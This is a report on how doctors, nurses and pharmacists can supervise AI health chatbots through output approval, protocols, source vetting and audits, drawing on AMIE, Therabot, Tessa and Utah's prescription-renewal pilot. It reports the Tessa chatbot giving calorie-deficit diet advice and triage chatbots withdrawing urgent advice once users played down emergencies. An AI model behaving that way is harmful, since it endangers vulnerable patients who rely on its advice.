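# What clinicians can do to oversee an AI health chatbot: approving outputs, writing protocols, reviewing sources and auditing samples

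## How a health chatbot works and where clinicians can intervene

A clinical chatbot is a conversational AI system that gives patients health information or advice, or takes steps in their care. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and composes its replies word by word. Some are general products that people also use for health, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Others come from hospitals, research groups or health companies and serve one group of patients, such as pregnant women or people with diabetes.

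Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can supervise a health chatbot by approving answers before they reach patients, writing the rules it must follow, vetting the documents it draws on, or reading a selection of past conversations. Layered oversight means splitting supervision across several of these tasks. People disagree about how to divide clinicians' time among them, mainly because there are far more conversations than clinicians could read.

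### Scale of use

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's own figure in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an earlier OpenAI figure of 230 million. Microsoft's tools, including Copilot and Bing, handle more than 50 million health questions a day, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights*.

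Surveys in the United States show the same growth among users. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May 2026 that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. A month later, the Pew Research Center survey *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) asked about any use, however infrequent. It found that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one health reason, including 25% who use them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% who use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

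About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the US happen outside normal clinic hours (8am to 5pm), according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). If a clinician had to read each answer before the patient saw it, the service would need night staff or patients would have to wait. Patients also can't be expected to catch the errors themselves. Liu and Liu point out that people without clinical expertise often cannot check such answers, yet KFF found that 69% of monthly users feel confident that they can tell true from false in what AI tools tell them about health.

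### One question, step by step

Suppose a woman in her thirtieth week of pregnancy writes that she has had a bad headache since the morning and asks what she can take for it. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a question would be handled by a chatbot for pregnant women in India, built with a company that runs a WhatsApp health service there.

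**Instructions to the model.** Before any patient uses the chatbot, its developers write a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation and that patients normally do not see. The Indian chatbot's developers used it to instruct the model to base its claims on retrieved evidence, avoid specific prescriptions and doses, and express uncertainty when the evidence is limited. The German rheumatology chatbots in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* ran on an OpenAI model that the developers had not retrained, so they could steer it only through the system prompt and the retrieved guideline text.

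Clinicians can write a protocol, a set of rules for what the chatbot may handle, what it must ask, and when it must stop or hand over the conversation. A change to the protocol affects every later conversation. Some developers also fix the order of the questions. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a prototype that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The software finds the chart that fits the complaint, and the model interprets the patient's replies and moves along the chart. In simulated conversations, the right chart was among the top three candidates 95.29% of the time, and the system moved through the charts correctly in 99.10% of tests. Real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly.

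**Triage.** In the Indian system, the woman's message first passes through a router, software that sorts messages by urgency. The router uses fixed patterns to identify the stage of pregnancy, then applies rules to detect explicit red flags, such as severe bleeding or loss of consciousness. A second component compares the meaning of the message with known symptom descriptions to catch indirect or colloquial wording. If the router finds an emergency, she receives a text that experts wrote in advance instead of a reply written by the model.

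Severe headache with changes in vision counts as a crisis during pregnancy because it can signal pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder. After birth, the same symptoms call for same-day care. The woman in the example mentioned a headache but not her vision. Whether that is enough to trigger a warning, or at least a further question, is a clinical decision that applies to every later patient who writes something similar. Jha and colleagues tested the triage step on 150 labelled messages and report that it caught 86.7% of the emergencies. A more sensitive setting would miss fewer emergencies but send more women to hospital unnecessarily.

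**Retrieval from the knowledge base.** If the router lets the message through, the system looks for relevant passages before the model writes anything. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, has three stages, which *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* lists as indexing, retrieval and generation:

- In indexing, the developers split the documents into short passages, and software converts each passage into a series of numbers that represents its meaning.
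- In retrieval, the software does the same with the patient's question and picks the passages whose numbers lie closest, often combining this with an ordinary keyword search.
- In generation, the model receives those passages together with the question, the system prompt and the conversation so far, and writes an answer from them.

Retrieval is meant to reduce the plausible but false statements a model can produce when it relies only on what it learned in training. How well it works depends on the documents and on which passages the search finds. Jha and colleagues warn that a passage can be on the right topic and still omit the decisive qualifier. For the woman with the headache, a passage about painkillers in pregnancy would be of limited use, and possibly dangerous, without the passage that says when a headache needs urgent care.

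Clinicians decide which documents belong in the knowledge base and which versions are current. The rheumatology developers included only the latest valid German guideline for each disease, while the kidney-disease chatbots in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* used international guidelines dating from 2009 to 2024, along with Korean-language resources. A chatbot can retrieve a mistaken or outdated passage in any later conversation on the same subject, so correcting the passage can also affect all of those conversations.

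Once the model has drafted an answer, developers may add further checks before the patient sees it. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, gives two examples. A generative version of the therapy chatbot Woebot filtered all responses, so participants never saw wholly unconstrained model output. Another system, TeaBot, could decline to answer when its confidence fell below a threshold.

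A doctor, nurse or pharmacist can also do the checking. Under per-output approval, they read each draft and accept, edit or reject it before it takes effect. In the example, a midwife might see that the draft names a painkiller without asking about vision or blood pressure, and add those questions. The edit helps only this woman unless somebody turns it into a rule for later patients with the same headache.

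**Escalation.** A chatbot should hand some conversations over to a human clinician. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a system for patients who have recently left hospital, which sends a case straight to a clinician if the patient reports chest pain, severe bleeding, a severe allergic reaction or suicidal thoughts. These triggers are fixed in the software and work independently of the language model. The Indian chatbot only displays emergency text telling the patient to seek care, and she must get there herself.

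Clinicians decide which triggers go on the list, which applies to every conversation, and the clinician who receives a case decides what to do for that patient. Where engineers put the list also matters. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports tests of triage chatbots with simulated users who first described an emergency and then played it down. The chatbots often recognised the emergency but later withdrew the urgent advice. In a deployment in Kenya, the chatbot at first kept its urgent advice in only 2 of 9 scenarios. Written rules in the prompt helped, but several failures came from the routing software around the model, so the developers had to change that too. After the revisions, the versions built on ChatGPT and on MedGemma, a medical model, kept the urgent advice in every scenario of this kind. A clinician who approves a rule therefore also needs to know whether the software still applies it several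 messages later.

Finally, the system stores a log of the conversation, which clinicians can review later. The rheumatology chatbots stored their logs under random identifiers and did not automatically delete them during the study. Patients could type anything, so the text itself could still identify them. In *Generative AI Chatbot for Diabetes Management*, specialists in family medicine read patients' conversations and judged whether the answers were accurate, whether the chatbot handled high-risk situations safely, and whether it kept to verified information. They also listed what needed improvement. Such a review usually comes too late for the patient who asked, although a clinician who finds a dangerous answer may still be able to contact the patient if the service knows who they are. Whether the review helps other patients depends on what the developers change afterwards.

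### Information, advice and action

The chatbot could respond to the woman's request in three ways, and clinician review would mean something different for each. It could explain which painkillers are generally considered safe in pregnancy, tell her what to do about this headache given her blood pressure and history, or send an order to a pharmacy.

General health information is the same for everyone who asks, and its accuracy seldom depends on the reader, so clinicians can check much of it in advance. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has published a testing framework for a general health advice chatbot, which it defines as one that makes no clinical recommendations and offers advice such as "stay hydrated". The chatbot passes its output to non-clinical staff, such as a scheduler or a nutritionist. But the definition also allows the chatbot to triage appointments by severity, which requires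 facts about the person, so the boundary between general and personal advice is not firm.

Personal advice uses those facts. The kidney-disease trial shows the difference, because its developers built two chatbots with the same model, retrieval and knowledge base but personalised only one. Since July 2026, US users have also been able to give ChatGPT access to their medical records and Apple Health data. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the service as a support for medical care and does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, and that ChatGPT cannot alter providers' records.

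A reviewer who sees only a chatbot's answer to a personal health question can miss what is wrong with it. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 health conversations. They had another language model rate the safety of the answers, and it rated 8–12% of conversations about general health information as high-risk, compared with 33–48% of those about symptoms and conditions. When the model also received what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the overall high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations rated safe in isolation were rated unsafe with this history included. The exact percentages should be treated with caution because no clinician made the ratings and the users were paid volunteers, but the rise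 is still a good reason to give reviewers the patient's history along with the answer.

Actions change something outside the conversation. Amazon One Medical's Health AI, which EMARKETER mentions, answers health questions but also books appointments and manages medications. An action takes effect at a definite moment, so a clinician can stop it before then. A clinician reviewing a prescription renewal has to check whether the drug and dose are still right for the patient, and good wording in the chat is no evidence of that. Many actions are trivial, and a wrongly booked appointment is only a nuisance, but a wrongly renewed drug can injure someone. Since one product can inform, advise and act within a few minutes, it makes more sense to classify each output than the whole product.

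### A running example

The forms of oversight are easier to compare using the same figures. A hypothetical clinical chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month, and 1 in 1,000 contains a serious error, meaning one that could cause real harm if the patient relied on it. That makes 100 serious errors a month. These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe an actual service.

The assumed error rate is low compared with some published results. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that roughly one in five health conversations received a high-risk rating, which would mean about 20,000 of the 100,000. But their threshold was much broader, since a single answer rated "somewhat unsafe" was enough, and they measured risk without knowing whether anyone was harmed. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a structured test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergency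 cases. The test used written cases, and emergencies are only part of ordinary use.

A service is harder to supervise when its errors are rare. A clinician who read conversations at random would find a serious error in one of every 1,000, on average. The report later calculates how many of the 100 errors a clinician would find by reading a sample, and how many hours the reading would take.

### Where clinical time should go

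Four views dominate the discussion:

- **Approve every consequential output.** A clinician should accept anything that could change a patient's care before it takes effect, because at that moment it is still possible to prevent the harm.
- **Control the rules and the sources.** Clinicians should spend their time on protocols and on the knowledge base, where one decision reaches all 100,000 conversations.
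- **Audit samples and reduce review in stages.** A new service should start under close human review, which its operators then reduce step by step as results accumulate.
- **Let automated graders extend clinicians' judgement.** Clinicians write the criteria, and a model applies them to far more conversations than people could read.

Developers already commonly use automated graders when building chatbots. Hundreds of physicians help OpenAI write detailed scoring rubrics for its health evaluations. Jha and colleagues used a grading model on 781 real patient questions, with criteria that clinicians had helped design. The model's scores were comparable to those of human experts, but the experts' written comments revealed systematic differences that the scores had not shown.

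These views are compatible, and the Indian chatbot combines parts of several, using emergency texts written by experts, a vetted set of documents, a grading model and validation by clinicians. People disagree about what a service may leave out. Someone who trusts the protocols may see no need for a clinician to read a renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and someone who trusts the grading model may want to stop the monthly manual audit.

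## The case for a clinician approving every consequential output

Under per-output approval, a chatbot can draft a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a prescription renewal, but only a clinician can put it into effect. The rule doesn't have to cover every greeting or question about symptoms, but it may have to cover advice to stay home instead of going to hospital.

### Licensed judgement about one patient

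Clinicians need a license to diagnose and treat patients, and they are accountable for their decisions. Supporters of clinician approval argue that this should still hold when software writes the first draft.

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider had already prescribed the drug. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which has eight physicians and three physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. A later section covers the pilot and the dispute, but the Board's reasoning applies to any chatbot that acts on a patient's treatment.

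The Board argues that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" and doesn't just repeat an earlier decision. The clinician has to check that the medicine still works and look for side effects, contraindications and interactions with new drugs, and may have to adjust the dose. The Board warns that without this assessment, patients could stay on outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years.

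Suppose a man has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years and asks for another 90-day supply. Since the last renewal he has lost a lot of weight and started to feel dizzy when he stands up, so he may now need a lower dose. A chatbot with a good protocol might ask about dizziness, but it will ask about weight only if the people who wrote the protocol thought to include it or the model happens to ask. A doctor who reads his record or knows him might still notice the weight loss.

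Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer advocacy organisation, supported the Board and extended the argument to diagnosis, triage and treatment recommendations. It wants each decision to be attributable to a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances". That would rule out letting the system continue alone after physicians check the first batch of cases, because later patients would get no individual review.

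Public Citizen also argues that software holds no medical licence and has no professional duties, and that an injured patient may struggle to find out who was responsible. The group therefore asks for records of the information the system used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded.

Neither letter includes data on how many harmful renewals a clinician's review prevents. The Board relies on its members' experience, and Public Citizen points out that independent evidence on the safety of AI renewals is limited. Software could also handle part of the Board's list well, such as checking every request, without fatigue, for known drug interactions or an overdue blood test. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a drug still helps a particular patient enough to justify its side effects.

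Approval can also prevent harm, because a clinician can reject a faulty draft before it reaches the patient. By the time a later audit finds a serious error, the patient may already have taken the wrong drug. Approval works only if the clinician notices the error, though, and reviewers miss some.

Public Citizen warns that professionals come under pressure to approve quickly where managers want speed, and that supervision can then turn into "rubber-stamp approval". It asks medical boards to require records of when clinicians intervene in, override or reject outputs. These records would show if a reviewer never rejects anything, although a low rejection rate could also mean that the drafts are good.

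### How guardrailed AMIE works

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot from Google that takes medical histories and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) presents guardrailed AMIE, a version designed around approval by a physician. It may question the patient but must not give individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. Recommendations include drugs, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes.

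A consultation runs as follows:

1. **Taking the history.** The chatbot asks about the complaint, earlier illnesses, family history and medicines. When it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart.
2. **Screening the replies.** A second component checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts.
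3. **Closing the conversation.** The chatbot summarises what the patient has told it, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. **Drafting.** The system writes a clinical note in a standard format with four parts: the patient's account, measurable findings, an assessment with possible diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
5. **Reviewing.** A physician opens a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, and can edit the note and the message.
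6. **Deciding.** The physician either sends the message, with or without edits, or asks for a follow-up consultation because the information is not good enough.

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen. All of them wanted access to the full conversation so they could see how the system had reached its conclusions. The physician doesn't have to be present during the conversation and can review the case later.

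One of the published test cases shows what the physician contributes. An actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When she asked whether it could be something serious such as cancer, the chatbot replied that it could not give a diagnosis. After it summarised her symptoms and asked whether it had missed anything, she mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding. The reviewing physician added safety advice to the message. But the final plan still did not name an acid-reducing drug and its dose, or a test for the bacterium that causes many ulcers. The plans from the human comparison groups, which a physician had also reviewed, included these.

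### What the simulated consultations found

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases. Half involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage, and the other half did not. An actor played each case three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. The clinicians worked by text under the same ban on individual advice, and wrote the same kind of note and message.

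Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts, and 19 others rated the results. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that the actors, reviewing physicians and raters did not know whether the chatbot or a human had taken the history. Some may have guessed, since the chatbot's notes were much longer.

| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
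|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis, as judged by a language model | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The chatbot also covered 64.2% of the red-flag symptoms that the case writers considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the human groups. It still left out about a third, although a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them in every case.

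The physicians' edits give much less support to the case for approval. They improved the diagnostic part of the chatbot's notes in only 6.7% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%. Independent raters thought the physicians had not appropriately edited 43.3% of the chatbot's messages. Overall, Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after editing.

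They suggest several explanations. Nobody had trained the reviewing physicians for this task. The physicians edited with different readers in mind, including patients, colleagues and billing departments, while the raters may have cared about other things. A good first draft also has more room to get worse than to get better. Some edits did help. Recommendations for follow-up improved, and the physicians consistently corrected details that the chatbot had invented.

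These results weaken the claim that a physician's review improves the average draft. But the main reason for requiring review is to prevent rare disasters. Review that made 59 notes slightly worse could still be worthwhile if it stopped one dangerous plan, and a study of only 60 cases is too small to measure how often that happens.

Reviewing a case from guardrailed AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier AMIE study, though this is only a rough guide because the figures come from separate studies. Physicians described the editing as mentally demanding, and they took slightly longer to review the chatbot's cases than the human groups' cases, probably because the chatbot's notes were long. Each case still needs more than half the physician time of a normal consultation, which a later section compares with the number of conversations.

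Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the study as a contest between AI and clinicians. They designed the workflow for a chatbot, and the clinicians had no practice in withholding a diagnosis during a consultation. Actors with prepared cases played the patients, and they typed their answers, which leaves out much of an ordinary visit. The figure for advice-free consultations comes from a single rating per case, although people often disagree about what counts as individual advice. In an earlier exercise, three medical students agreed on 80% of the turns they labelled. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employed all the researchers.

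### Watching the conversation live

Approval is easy to confuse with supervising a conversation as it happens or reading it afterwards. In the previous section's example of the pregnant woman with a headache, a midwife who approves outputs reads the draft before the woman does and can withhold it. A midwife supervising live sees the answer at the same time as the woman and has to interrupt before the woman acts on it. If the midwife reads the conversation that evening, she can phone the woman, who may already have taken a painkiller and gone to bed.

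A second AMIE study used live supervision with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. Unlike the guardrailed version, this AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, without a physician approving the list first, and presented them as topics to discuss with their doctor.

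Seven internal medicine physicians took turns as supervisors. They watched each chat on the patient's shared screen over a video call, with their own camera and microphone off. Their instructions were to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others;
- significant distress caused by the chat;
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement;
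- a request from the patient to stop.

Immediately afterwards, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same call and corrected any errors. The researchers ran a pilot with ten patients, then paused recruitment to check that the supervision worked.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but they spoke to the patient three times. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still in the future. The first two concerned patient safety, so counting only stops understates what the supervisors did.

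Zero stops in 100 chats is good evidence that this chatbot did not often alarm an attentive physician when it talked to this kind of patient, but weak evidence about rare events. Even if 3 in every 100 such chats called for a stop, a run of 100 without one would happen about 5% of the time. At the running example's rate of one serious error per 1,000 conversations, 100 conversations would contain no serious error about 90% of the time. The researchers also switched to a faster model after 50 patients because of delays, so each version had only about 50 chats.

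The choice of patients lowered the risk as well. Clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the study excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or had mental health complaints. None of the patients went on to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send a real patient there when necessary. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge the chatbot or try to mislead it.

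Two people who started the chat had to leave the study because a pregnancy or a mental health problem came up during the conversation. In both cases, the clinic's record listed one reason for the visit, but the patient wanted to talk about another. This is a small example of the Board's point about individual patients. The study had a rule for these situations, but the information needed to apply it appeared only once the patient started talking.

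Live supervision also has practical drawbacks. A physician has to stay for the whole chat, even when it runs long because the patient types slowly. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer for screen-sharing, and device problems kept about 7% of those enrolled from finishing. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement resource-intensive but think it can serve as a gold standard for safety oversight.

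The appointment that followed was meant to be another check, since the doctor received the transcript and a summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys doctors completed, they reported that they had not had a chance to read either. Anyone running a service that relies on a later appointment to catch errors needs to know whether the doctor has opened the file.

### Reading messages after delivery

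Therabot is a mental health chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Its 2025 trial often comes up in discussions of close human supervision because staff monitored every message. Psychiatric News reports that 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating took part. Therabot was given to 106 of them immediately, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for another four, while the other 104 waited eight weeks for access. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that symptoms among users fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety.

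Accounts of the monitoring differ. Vedadi and colleagues describe it as partly automated and partly "real-time", with conversations able to reach a clinician within minutes. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* says that clinicians supervised all responses and intervened when the chatbot gave inappropriate content such as medical advice. Neither description makes clear whether users had already seen a message when a clinician intervened.

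The Mental Elf, a blog that summarises mental health research, reports more specifically that trained staff checked all responses "post-transmission" and contacted the participant to correct any that were inappropriate. Brodeur and colleagues also describe staff contacting patients after an inappropriate response. Staff probably checked messages soon after delivery, perhaps within minutes in urgent cases, so the trial is an example of prompt review after delivery rather than approval.

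It is also unclear who did most of the checking. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist who led the project, personally monitored all messages. If so, the checker was an expert who knew the chatbot unusually well, and an ordinary service could not assume its own checks would be as good.

The trial could not show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot and how much from its human monitors, because everyone who used Therabot was supervised and the comparison group had no chatbot. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that such systems can endanger users in a mental health crisis if no clinician oversees them.

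Some services have staff read only the conversations that software flags. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants set off an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none met the criteria for contacting the participant. Reading only flagged conversations takes far less time than reading them all, but staff will miss a dangerous conversation that doesn't trigger an alert, and two hours can be too long in a crisis.

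### Treatment plans and fast exchanges

A treatment plan is well suited to approval because the decision comes at one identifiable moment. By then the chatbot has gathered the patient's history, and the physician can check the plan against both that history and the patient's record. Many plans can also wait an hour or a day without harm. A patient with mild, long-standing joint pain loses little if the advice arrives the next morning.

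In an exchange of short messages, by contrast, each question depends on the answer before it. The 100 earlier AMIE conversations that Vedadi and colleagues had labelled turn by turn contained 1,309 turns, or about 13 each. If a clinician had to approve every message, they might have to make a dozen small decisions for one patient, most of them about harmless questions, and the patient would have to wait each time.

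The French company Alan has come close to this with its chatbot Mo. A general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. If the patient had to wait the full 15 minutes each time, ten replies would take two and a half hours. Few people would continue for that long, and a patient who gives up halfway may get no advice.

Guardrailed AMIE avoids most of this delay by having the chatbot ask the questions and the physician approve only the advice. However, the physician may then find nothing wrong with a plan because the chatbot never asked the question that would have changed it. The review screen partly addresses this by showing the full transcript and offering a follow-up consultation, but the physician still has to notice what is missing.

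In urgent cases, such as chest pain, the chatbot has to be able to tell the person to call an ambulance without waiting for a doctor's approval. In interviews, the reviewing physicians in the guardrailed AMIE study asked to be able to phone the patient directly, order tests or arrange emergency care, in addition to the two options on their screen.

Approval is hardest to apply in therapy, where the conversation is the treatment and there may be no separate plan to hold for approval. A reply to someone who has just described a panic attack is consequential, but it loses much of its value if it arrives an hour later. A service could still require approval for some steps, such as advice to change a medicine, and have clinicians supervise the rest live or read it soon afterwards.

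## Writing the protocols that the chatbot must follow

A protocol could make the chatbot ask every pregnant patient with a headache about her vision and blood pressure before it mentions painkillers, whereas a midwife's edit to one draft reply helps only one woman. Supporters of this approach argue that writing rules is the best use of a clinician's time because each rule applies to every later conversation.

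Suppose that 10 of the 100 serious errors a month in the running example come from the same gap, such as a missing question about blood thinners, and that a new rule works nine times out of ten. Clinicians might need a week to write and test the rule, but it would then prevent nine serious errors a month for as long as it stayed in force.

Utah lets physicians approve an AI system's outputs by setting a protocol for it. A licensed physician approves every AI-generated refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The prescription carries a physician's name either way, so a doctor can be the named prescriber for patients whose requests they have never read.

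A mistake in a protocol can harm many more patients than a doctor misreading one blood test, because a wrong threshold affects everyone whose result falls on the wrong side of it.

Nurses who give advice by telephone have worked from protocols for decades. Many call centres in the United States use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, named after the two physicians who developed them. The nurse picks the protocol for the caller's main complaint and asks its questions in order of urgency, starting with signs that the caller needs an ambulance. The first "yes" determines how soon the caller should get care. The nurse can still choose more urgent care than the protocol requires, for instance if the caller sounds short of breath. A text chatbot can't hear its users, so its protocol has to include questions about signs that a nurse would notice by listening.

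### What a protocol contains

A usable protocol covers at least the following:

- **Permitted scope.** This states what the chatbot may do. August AI, a company in a newer Utah pilot, may refill existing, non-controlled maintenance drugs for stable adults for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a dose, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).
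- **Excluded patients.** Nolla Health's acne chatbot, also in Utah, has to block or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, among others.
- **Required questions.** The chatbot has to ask these even if the patient seems well.
- **Red flags.** These need everyday wording as well as medical terms, because few patients will write "melena" when their stools look like tar.
- **Thresholds.** Nolla's chatbot must not treat acne that scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. "Severe acne" alone would leave the decision to the model.
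- **Escalation route and deadline.** The protocol names who receives the case, how quickly they must respond, and what happens if they don't.
- **Wording for emergencies.** Clinicians write this text in advance, as they did for the Indian maternal health chatbot.
- **Owner, version and review date.** A named clinician approves changes. The version number lets an investigator see which rules applied on the day something went wrong.

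Utah's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, is detailed in some of these areas and vague in others. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists eight topics the chatbot must cover: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it works, side effects, interactions, recent changes in health (including overdue blood tests), allergies, and symptoms. It also requires written approval for any change to the safety protocol.

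But the agreement requires a case to go to a physician when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds". It doesn't state those thresholds. It also requires immediate attention for urgent cases without setting a time limit, and it bases the number of renewals on the accepted standard of care. Doctronic may keep exact figures in its internal documents, but two careful doctors reading only the agreement could disagree about whether the chatbot should have escalated a particular case.

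A scope statement that looks firm can also be unclear. CHAI rules out clinical recommendations for its general health advice chatbot, but its list of users includes doctors and nurses who use it for preliminary patient assessments. Developers must then decide whether a summary for the doctor counts as a clinical recommendation.

### How a written rule becomes behaviour

Developers have four main ways to build a rule into a chatbot, and they often combine them.

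| Method | How it works | How firmly it binds the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Developers write the rule into the system prompt | Weakly: the model usually complies but can overlook the rule or drop it later in the conversation |
| Separate classifier | Another program checks each message or draft and triggers a fixed response | Firmly when it detects the problem, but it misses some cases |
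| Fixed decision flow | Ordinary software chooses the next question and the outcome, while the model phrases questions and interprets replies | Firmly for the order and outcome, but a misread reply leads to the wrong branch |
| Hard block | Software refuses an action, whatever the model has written | Most firmly, but only for facts that the software can check |

A language model composes its reply from probabilities, so an instruction makes a forbidden sentence much less likely but not impossible. A hard block works outside the model, so a patient can't persuade the chatbot to ignore it.

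Drug lists suit hard blocks because software can check a drug's name against the list before it sends anything to a pharmacy. Utah's agreement, for example, forbids Doctronic's AI to renew any drug that is not on the attached list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public update on the pilot, reports hard stops against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. Outside testers who tried to defeat the safeguards found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office considers harm to typical users unlikely.

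Outside records can also make a rule easier to enforce, because the check depends less on the patient's own account. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* states that the company verifies each patient's identity, checks earlier prescriptions through the Surescripts network and uses a commercial drug database to screen for interactions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the agreement requires the system to pass the case to a Utah-licensed provider.

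Blocking "unstable" patients in software is much harder, because the system first has to determine whether a patient is stable and may have only the patient's answers to go on. If the model classifies "I've had a few funny turns" as insignificant, the software won't block that patient.

### Tessa: from scripted replies to generated ones

Many early mental health chatbots used replies that people had written in advance, which avoided the problem of steering a model. Psychologists and other researchers, including Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis, built one of these chatbots, Tessa, to help prevent eating disorders. It led users through a short body-image programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk, concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more among Tessa's users than in a waiting-list group.

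The scripted version had weaknesses too. It sometimes misinterpreted a distressing message and replied with ready-made encouragement, but it could not invent a diet plan.

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. In May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell publicly reported that Tessa had suggested losing one to two pounds a week, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice can reinforce an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline soon afterwards.

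Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in a 2022 upgrade, and that its contract with NEDA covered the change. NEDA said it had not known about the feature and would not have approved it. Fitzsimmons-Craft said the weight-loss advice had not come from her team's programme.

A scripted chatbot needs no rule against diet advice, because it can send only what its writers have written. Once a company adds generated replies, the writers have to write rules against everything they deliberately left out of the script, and test those rules. A single test question about how many calories to cut might have exposed the problem before any user saw it.

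### Apixaban and flecainide in Utah

Apixaban is a blood thinner that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat and treats blood clots. Continuing it in a patient who has started to bleed is dangerous, but interrupting it is also dangerous because a clot may form. A protocol that makes the chatbot refuse all doubtful requests would therefore put some patients at risk of a clot.

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about apixaban and several other drugs on Doctronic's list. In response, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed more specific rules. For apixaban, they would work as follows:

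1. Before each refill, the chatbot asks about unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood, and prolonged bleeding from small injuries.
2. It asks about neurological signs that could point to bleeding in the brain.
3. It asks whether the patient has recently started aspirin or a painkiller such as ibuprofen, and whether they have had or plan to have an invasive procedure.
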